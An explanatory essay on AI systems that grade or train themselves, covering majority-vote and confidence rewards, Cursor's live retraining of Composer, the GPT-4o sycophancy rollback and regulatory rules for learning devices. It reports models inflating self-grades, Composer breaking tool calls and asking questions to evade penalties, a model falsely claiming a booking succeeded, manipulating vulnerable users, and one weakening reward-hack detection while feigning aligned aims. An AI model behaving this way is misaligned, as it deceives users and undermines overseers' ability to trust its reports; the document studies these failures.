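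ROUGE probably overstates that overconfidence, because a good summary gets a low score if its wording differs from the reference. A model that gives such a summary 0.75 may be more accurate than ROUGE. The fall in the external score from 0.20 to 0.05 is stronger evidence of harm, since both figures are on the same scale.

Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. When the program ignored the grades, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was near zero or negative. Africa and Ting suggest that a sure payoff is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where honest work earns less. This fits the proof, because the guaranteed advantage of 1 − r is small when r is close to 1.

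Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. That is possible because a grade of 1 gives the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong. Once almost every grade is 1, the reward also stops differing from its recent average, so further training has little effect on answers or grades.

The experiment used two fairly small models, three tasks and the simplest possible manipulation. Africa and Ting note that larger models might inflate their grades less or exploit the reward in subtler ways. A model might also inflate grades that don't affect its reward if it could infer that people use them to decide whether to deploy it, but the experiment did not test this.

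### The model as its own judge

Researchers usually use a model's self-assessment less directly. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. The model judges its own answers, and training makes the answers it rates higher more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this line of work as mainly about following open-ended instructions. Such instructions have no answer key, so it is harder to notice when the model misjudges an answer.

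Comparing answers to the same request removes the simplest way to cheat. If the judge adds 0.3 to every grade, the ranking stays the same and the model gains nothing. Wahi (2026) makes the same point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* about any score that equals true quality plus a constant.

A bias towards one kind of answer doesn't cancel out in this way. If the judge overrates long answers, training makes long answers more common. Training also changes the judge, because the judge uses the same parameters, but nothing in the method ensures that the judge improves.

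### Majority vote as the reward

In mathematics, a model can grade itself by checking whether its answers agree. Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, because it trains the model on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
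3. Each solution earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. The model trains on 32 of the solutions.

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 (500 problems). On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the gain may come from finishing answers properly rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest level of MATH-500 (25.9%) than on the middle level (36.3%). Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%.

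The gains also depend on the model and the subject. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 30 steps on each of three test sets. The model's scores rose by 21 and 28 points on two of them but by only 0.3 on the third, where it had started at 1.5%.

### How wrong labels can still help

Suppose a model is rewarded when its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often. It answers A 40% of the time and B, the correct answer, 35% of the time. Only A earns a reward, so training makes A more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the most likely answer tends to 1, whether or not it is right. On this question, agreement rises from 40% toward 100% while accuracy falls from 35% toward zero.

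Average accuracy can still improve. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 40. Half its answers are correct on the 60, and a quarter are correct on the 40, so accuracy starts at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40%. If the model learns to always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but it now gets 40 questions wrong every time.

Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy could rise above the share of questions on which the majority was right at the start, in one case by more than 20 points, though by this reasoning it shouldn't. Part of their explanation is what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 even though the label is also wrong. If ten solutions give the answer 5 three times, the correct answer 12 once, and six other wrong answers, the label is 5, but the six other wrong answers still earn 0. At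 the start of an AIME run, 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

But reward accuracy can be misleading. In the example with ten solutions, six of the ten rewards are correct, but the only answer rewarded is wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each update applies the summed gradients from many questions to the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch of one run, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the update raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

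This works because wrong labels on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the correct labels share a direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some correct rewards, either at random or by a rule based on answer length. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the update from the correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

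| Rewards flipped | Cosine, flipped at random | Cosine, flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1. Random errors did not change the direction, but the same number of errors that shared a pattern eventually reversed it. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones.

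The improvement carried over to questions outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong at first, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times the number expected by chance.

These training runs were short and used only one model. Training with majority-vote rewards also improved accuracy less than training on true answers. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the model's majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and reached 84.5% with true answers. The errors in successive updates also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they built up somewhat faster than unrelated errors would.

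The model does get worse at some individual questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports competition problems that a small model solved by majority vote before training but failed afterward. The paper attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong labels. If the correct answer stops appearing among the samples, majority voting cannot recover it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes safeguards, which raised one model's average accuracy from 57.6% to 59.7%.

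### Collapse into a single answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward with larger training sets and longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on others. On all three, accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. On two of them, majority-vote rewards did about as well as rewards based on true answers.

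The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept improving the model. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with "1", surrounded by meaningless text. For example, it gave that answer when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, although the correct answer is eight.

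A model that always answers "1" gets the maximum score under this reward, because all its answers to each question agree. The reward depends only on whether the answers match one another, so a model that ignores the question can score as well as one that solves it.

Agreement can therefore rise while accuracy falls in two ways. The model may settle on a wrong answer to one question, which does limited damage because such errors largely cancel across a batch. Or it may learn a habit that produces agreement on every question, such as writing "1". That habit pushes the parameters in the same direction each time, much as the length rule did, so a larger batch doesn't cancel its effect.

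Wilson and colleagues may have stopped too early to see this. Their runs covered 20 updates of 256 questions, or 5,120 in all. On DAPO, each update used 16 questions, and accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and settings differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

Small test sets seem to be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer each time it attempted a given problem, for almost every problem, but accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that learning then stopped, because when every solution to a problem earns the same reward, subtracting the average leaves zero. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, and giving one identical answer to every problem removes all of that variation at once. This may also explain why TTRL, which mostly used small test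 sets, reported steady gains.

Other experiments found similar declines. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy under majority-vote training fell sharply on three Qwen models, while a variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that prolonged training was stable in only one case, when a model specialised in mathematics was trained by majority vote on mathematics problems.

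Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of the problems with their true answers, a small outside check on the vote. Accuracy peaked at almost the same update on every test set, so this check showed when to stop.
- **Using easier problems.** They trained on only the easiest third, which they could also select without true answers by taking the problems with the most agreement. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data. The reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to learn from, and they acknowledge that longer training might still cause a collapse.
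- **Freezing the labels.** The original model voted once on every problem before training, and those labels never changed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.

### Confidence as the reward

A model can also grade itself without a vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's confidence as its only reward, in a method called Intuitor. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor's measure, self-certainty, is the average distance of these probabilities from an even spread:

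self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p),

where U gives every token the same probability and p is the model's own distribution. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61. The score has no maximum. The method compares seven solutions to the same problem and makes those with above-average certainty more likely.

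Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems:

| Test | Before training | Confidence as reward | True answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |

Rewarding the model's confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which the training data did not include. Zhao and colleagues think that rewarding the whole solution, not only the final answer, encourages fuller reasoning.

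Zhao and colleagues also compared two scorers, a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training. With the frozen copy, the model learned around the hundredth update to append a second problem that was already solved. The copy assigned very high confidence to this extra text, so the reward rose while the answers got longer and accuracy collapsed. When the model in training did the scoring, training stayed stable and they found no sign of reward hacking.

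That stability may not last in other set-ups. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 updates, even with the model that remained stable under majority vote. Measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest one reason. Rewarding confidence favours certain kinds of answer on every question, partly because of their length, so some of the resulting errors point in the same direction. On one Qwen model, the cosine between the confidence-based update and the correct update was 0.90, or 0.97 after they controlled for length. On two Llama models, it was 0.76 to 0.79 even with that control.

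### When the evaluator changes with the policy

Wahi distinguishes three ways in which optimisation can exploit an evaluator's mistakes. In the simplest, which requires no learning, a program draws several outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. In a small calculated example with five possible outputs, a single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. Keeping the highest-scoring of eight draws raises this to 0.68, but keeping the highest-scoring of 4,096 lowers it to 0.10, because the program then almost always finds a rare, poor output that the evaluator overrates.

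In fixed-evaluator adaptation, the system changes repeatedly while the evaluator stays the same. Wahi describes a system that revised its own written instructions to satisfy a judge model. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

In evaluator–policy co-adaptation, the evaluator changes along with the policy. Normally, people repair the evaluator after a system has exploited it, and the system then adapts to the repaired version. When a model grades itself, the evaluator changes with every update, whether or not the change is a repair. On the question about perfect squares, the answer "1" earns no reward while most of the model's answers are "8", but it earns full reward after the collapse.

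Limiting how far the model moves would limit this kind of drift. Wahi shows that, for a fixed evaluator whose errors span a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M√(d/2), where d is the KL divergence from the starting policy. With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the bound is 0.1. Majority vote isn't a fixed evaluator, but similar reasoning applies, because if a model's answers have barely changed, they will agree with each other about as often as before. Shafayat and colleagues included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, and the divergence still rose sharply. A stricter limit could have ruled out the collapse, though it would also have restricted how much the model could improve.

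Freezing the evaluator stabilised majority-vote training but led to collapse under the confidence reward. The results probably differed because the researchers froze different things. Shafayat and colleagues froze one label for each question, so the model could earn the reward only by writing that answer. Zhao and colleagues froze a scorer that still had to score whatever new text the model produced, and the model learned to produce text that the scorer rated too highly.

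Models may also learn less from frozen labels. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the correct update. But Shafayat and colleagues saw little loss in final accuracy. Neither result covers open-ended requests, where a program can't just count matching answers and the reward often has to come from a judge model or users.

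## A coding assistant retrained every few hours on live use

Users can react to an answer even when no program can check it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, converts its users' reactions into rewards and trains its model Composer on them while the product is in use. Composer's output therefore affects its own training data, because users are reacting to what it writes.

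### Rewarding a keypress

Cursor began with a smaller model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company had plenty of data on what people accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

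0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best to show nothing when p is below 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the benefit came from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

The training method, a policy gradient, needs data from the version of the model it is updating. After each update, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one to collect more. For Tab, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

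### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer handles larger jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. People work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns them into rewards.
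3. The training program uses the rewards to update all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of evaluations and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Training on real use removes the error that comes from simulating the user.

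Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, one of the evaluations used in the fourth step. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the typical request is only 390 characters, so the model has to work out what the engineer wanted. Cursor scores code quality, efficiency and the model's behaviour as well as correctness, and it updates the tasks as people use the product in new ways. The test is demanding, but Cursor applies it to several versions a day, which raises the chance that a bad one will pass by luck. Cursor's engineers may also use Composer differently than customers do.

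Cursor measured the effect by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users. Edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error.

### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request called a tool call. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which the tool call was invalid, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by writing a broken call. It learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail.

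A small calculation shows how training can produce this. Suppose 90% of calls are valid, a task succeeds 20% of the time when the call is valid, success earns +1, and failure earns −1. The training program uses no baseline, so it does not subtract an average from the rewards. Let z be the log-odds of a valid call, which is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 here. The policy gradient multiplies each reward by the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action rises with z, which is 0.1 for a valid call and −0.9 for a broken one.

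1. Valid calls earn 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. They make up 90% of calls, so their push on z is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.054.
2. If Cursor drops the broken calls, they add nothing. The total push is −0.054, and valid calls become rarer.
3. If broken calls count as −1, they add 0.1 × (−0.9) × (−1) = +0.09. The total push is +0.036, and valid calls become more common.

Dropping the broken calls also makes the problem accelerate, because the push toward them grows as they become more frequent. With a step size of 1, fewer than half of the calls on this task are valid after 23 steps.

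If Composer's success rate on a task is s, the push toward valid calls is 0.09(2s − 1) when Cursor drops the broken calls and 0.18s when it counts them as failures. Dropping broken calls therefore discourages valid calls only on tasks Composer fails more than half the time, and encourages valid calls on easier tasks. This fits Cursor's report that Composer broke its calls on tasks it would probably fail.

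Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and used it deliberately, but training can produce the same behaviour without such insight. A discarded attempt is worth 0 and an honest attempt at this task is worth −0.6, so gradient steps make discarded attempts more likely.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward could change the result. If the baseline were the average reward of the valid attempts at this task, there would be no incentive in either direction. But an average over many tasks, most of them easier, would be higher than this task's average reward, so the incentive would remain. Cursor has not published the rewards or the baseline it used, so the numbers here only illustrate the mechanism.

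Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. A single reward for a whole task is still imprecise, since one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the outcome. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which Cursor published in May 2026, describes a more precise method. Where the model made a mistake, the training program inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model without the hint towards those probabilities, for that step only. The model supplies its own training target, but in response to a hint from outside.

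### Questions instead of edits

Composer's second exploit was harder to recognise as a fault. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a question instead of editing avoided any penalty for bad code.

Cursor wants some of this behaviour, because a model that guesses at an ambiguous request wastes the user's time. But a quirk in the reward function, which the company does not explain, meant that the incentive never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share.

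Tab's reward suggests how such an incentive might work. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, and a question earns 0. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking only if the user is more than 50% likely to keep the result. If each question instead earns −0.3, the threshold falls to 35%. Without that penalty, the model can respond to every doubtful request with another question and never has to write the code.

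Asking questions instead of making hard edits can also raise the first of Cursor's reported measures, the share of edits that stay in the code, if it counts only the edits the model makes. Suppose users make 100 requests and the model makes an edit for each. Users keep 90% of the edits on 50 easy requests and half of those on 50 hard ones, or 70 in total. If the model instead answers 30 of the hard requests with questions, users keep 55 edits out of 70. The share kept rises from 70% to 79%, but users keep 15 fewer edits. Cursor corrected the fault and does not link its 2.28% gain to it, but the gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests led to an edit in each of the groups compared.

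### Who changed the reward

In both cases, people found the fault and rewrote the rule. Cursor does not describe any way for Composer to update its own reward function. The behaviour parameters θ change every five hours, but staff decide when to change the control parameters η, which include the reward for a question or a broken call.

Staff make such changes fairly often. While training Composer 2, Cursor watched for unwanted habits and occasionally added rewards to counter them, for example when the model began to leave long reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) divides this work into two loops. The outer loop uses feedback and comparisons between versions to decide what to test and which harder problems to train on, and the inner loop trains the model on those problems with shaped rewards. People therefore do much of what the meta-gradient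 did for the discount factor, but they work more slowly and see more of what has gone wrong.

Composer couldn't change its reward formula, as the two-weight chatbot did when it raised its score by changing the weights, but its actions affected which data counted. A broken call removed the whole attempt from the data, and asking a question kept the edit out of the reward. In both cases, Composer could avoid the part of the formula that might lower its score.

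### The case for learning in use

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a mistake. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working code and will object if they don't get it, so each exploit helps reveal a mistake in the training system.

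This argument holds only if, as they say themselves, the reward truly captures what users want. In the two exploits, it didn't. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor had dropped those examples. Staff caught the shift toward asking questions by watching the share of edits, and the reward alone would have let it continue.

Developers can also detect reward hacking in simulated training somewhat more easily than the argument suggests. For Composer 2.5, Cursor made practice tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. In one task, the model found a type checker's leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools, without relying on user complaints.

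Most users respond to an edit within an hour, so a flaw that appears a month later has no effect on the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks, because people will judge a finished result.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make a more general argument for continual learning, in which a system never stops adapting. Their argument covers systems that still receive a reward after release and work in a world too complex for any policy they could learn to be the best possible. Such a world keeps changing for four reasons:

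- The system's own actions alter it, as when a recommender changes what people like.
- Outside conditions shift, for example with the seasons or as machines wear out.
- The goals change, because of new regulations or new priorities.
- Situations arise that training never covered.

A fixed policy gets worse under these conditions until people notice and retrain it. Performance then jumps and starts to decline again. A continual learner uses the reward it is already receiving to avoid these declines.

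Their examples include Tab and a system at the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft's system began using live results to update how it matched drivers to riders. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested the system before its full release by switching between policies in live use.

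One objection to a system that keeps learning is that people can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learning system misbehaves, much as engineers pair an adaptive flight controller with a simple one.

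The main question is whether the reward can be trusted. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases where a signal exists and "can be trusted", and they count clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. These signals reliably record what people did, but they are less reliable as measures of whether the system served people well. The first item in the list of changes, that a system's actions change its users, is a reason for it to keep learning. But Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site shows that a system can also improve its score by changing its users.

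Behdin and colleagues want to go further than Cursor and have the system itself decide when and how to update. They also recommend methods that tune settings such as the step size during use. These methods would adjust η within the live loop, whereas staff at Cursor control it now.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into problems when user reactions gained influence over a model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts.

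The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the two-weight chatbot, a small change in how rewards are weighted can make training encourage a habit it used to discourage.

OpenAI's checks before release resembled Cursor's. The evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the version on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

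By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when comparisons between versions look good.

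The episode partly supports Cursor's argument, because within days wide use exposed a fault that the tests had missed. But it was people at OpenAI who drew the right conclusion from that use. The ratings had probably helped cause the fault, and more training on them might have made it worse. At one update every five hours, the two days of monitoring would have allowed nine more versions.

OpenAI released this update once, after making many separate changes. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

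### Models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues did isolate it in experiments, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated a cycle much like Cursor's. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training on those ratings produced the next version.

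In one set of conversations, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating when the model reported the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

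In another set, simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, gave good ratings to replies that supported them, and the model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made most of the users respond well to honest advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged only them. An average over all users would barely show the change.

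Two common remedies had limited effect. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason in a private scratchpad, it mostly rationalised whatever behaviour training had rewarded, so reading the scratchpad would not reliably have exposed the problem.

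These results are weaker evidence about real products because the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the conditions under which harmful replies earned good ratings, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Each vulnerable user's background also hinted that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which real users may reveal less plainly. The booking result needs fewer assumptions, because it requires only that people can't see what the tool did. A programmer can check code more easily than a traveller can check a hidden booking, but someone who accepts a long edit without reading it doesn't see what the tool did either.

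### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Composer's exploits wasted people's time but did little other harm. Still, the November 2025 study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gives a reason to correct such faults quickly. The model that had learned to cheat on programming tests tried to weaken code for detecting reward hacking. It also cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios and pretended to share its developers' aims, although the training had never rewarded either.

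Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model works with tools over many steps. Composer does this kind of work, so a release test made up of conversations could miss the problem. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

It is unclear how far this applies to live training. Permission to cheat removed most of the wider misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour seems to depend on what the model has learned to associate with cheating. A model may have no such associations with a broken tool call. Cursor reports no wider misbehaviour in Composer, and the Anthropic researchers did not train on live users.

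### Live training beyond Cursor

Few companies have published as much about live training as Cursor, but its account of Composer 2.5 concentrates on simulated tasks and does not mention the five-hour cycle. The *LLMOps database*, a collection of case summaries by the software vendor ZenML, describes a "flywheel" at the e-commerce company Shopify that trains models on experience from production. According to the summary, one Shopify agent trained this way gives better results than frontier models and responds faster. The claim is promising, but a vendor's summary is weak evidence for it.

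Data from one product can also train another company's model. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including people's interactions with code and tools. SpaceXAI had by then agreed to acquire Cursor. Grok was trained on a stored collection rather than in a live loop, but habits that users picked up from Composer could still pass into Grok through that data.

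Smaller teams can also retrain a model on live use. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version of Tab's training that uses a modified code-completion plugin. The plugin reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press the Tab key within ten seconds. It therefore reports a rejection when someone takes eleven seconds to read a good suggestion, which could push the model towards short suggestions.

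Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a research system meant to let deployed agents learn from small amounts of experience while keeping their earlier abilities. In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, Gradient Flow expects most teams to begin with something simpler, such as storing useful memories or revising a model's instructions, with a person approving each change. People can easily read and undo such changes. Before letting a model's weights change routinely, teams need protection against lost skills and users who deliberately supply bad data, and a reliable way to return to an earlier version.

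Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google Research proposal to separate a model's learning from its use. The model holds new information in short-term memory while people use it. During a scheduled "sleep", it takes no input, moves that information into its long-term weights and rehearses on examples it has generated itself. People set the training rules, and the method is still research. If Google adopted it in a product, there would be no public announcement when the model's knowledge changed.

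## Rules for products that keep learning after sale

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours because it doesn't need a regulator's permission. The maker of a patient monitor or an aircraft system usually does, and the regulator normally approves one fixed version. If the product keeps learning after that, the version in use is no longer the one the regulator examined. Rules in the United States and the European Union deal with this by letting makers declare some future changes before the first sale.

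### The predetermined change control plan

A company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the US. It has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to avoid repeated applications, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The company includes a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

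The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for AI software should contain:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks, which the company sets in advance.
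3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

These are recommendations, though the law behind them is binding. The FDA's current edition dates from August 2025, and Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* lists the same three parts for it.

The protocol compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing it with the original keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed, as small policy changes could under the 2017 PPO penalty.

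The FDA illustrates the plan with an imaginary intensive care program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a set margin of the original's. If a retrained version passes the tests, the company records the change, updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. The company doesn't release a version that fails, but it does record the failure.

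If the retrained program can also predict instability before it begins, the company can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan included neither the claim nor a method of testing it. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what the right answer was. The plan allowed the retraining, but the company needs a new application because it didn't follow the protocol. A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of the device or a court order.

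In February 2020, before the law changed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance together with a plan for later changes to the device. Caption Guidance helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart.

### Updates without a human decision

A plan has to specify whether a person decides on each update or the software makes it automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that companies limit the range of automatic changes and discuss them with the agency before applying.

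The company also describes how often the device will change, which can range from once a year to continuously. All devices may change in the same way, or each may adapt to its own hospital or patient. If they adapt locally, the plan has to explain which local conditions justify a change. The FDA suggests that companies consider questions such as how they will monitor performance after an update and when they would go back to an earlier version.

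The guidance sets no general limit on how far or how fast a device may change itself. The FDA decides case by case, based on the benefits and risks of the device and the proposed changes.

### Continued learning in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and safety components of certain regulated products. Before sale, these systems need a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

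Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This description resembles the American plan, but an outside reviewer may never see it, because providers themselves assess the systems for many of the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

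Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of systems that keep learning must develop them to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The American guidance partly addresses the same risk in its advice on data and monitoring, but it has no separate rule about loops. The Act's rule is broad and gives no measure of how strong a loop may be.

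Providers also have to monitor their systems after sale. *Recital 155*, on the European Commission's site, says this should help them deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning.

None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

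### Learning in operation in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but excludes those that keep learning in operation. A learned controller that kept adjusting itself in flight, as the X-15's autopilot did, would therefore fall outside that guidance.

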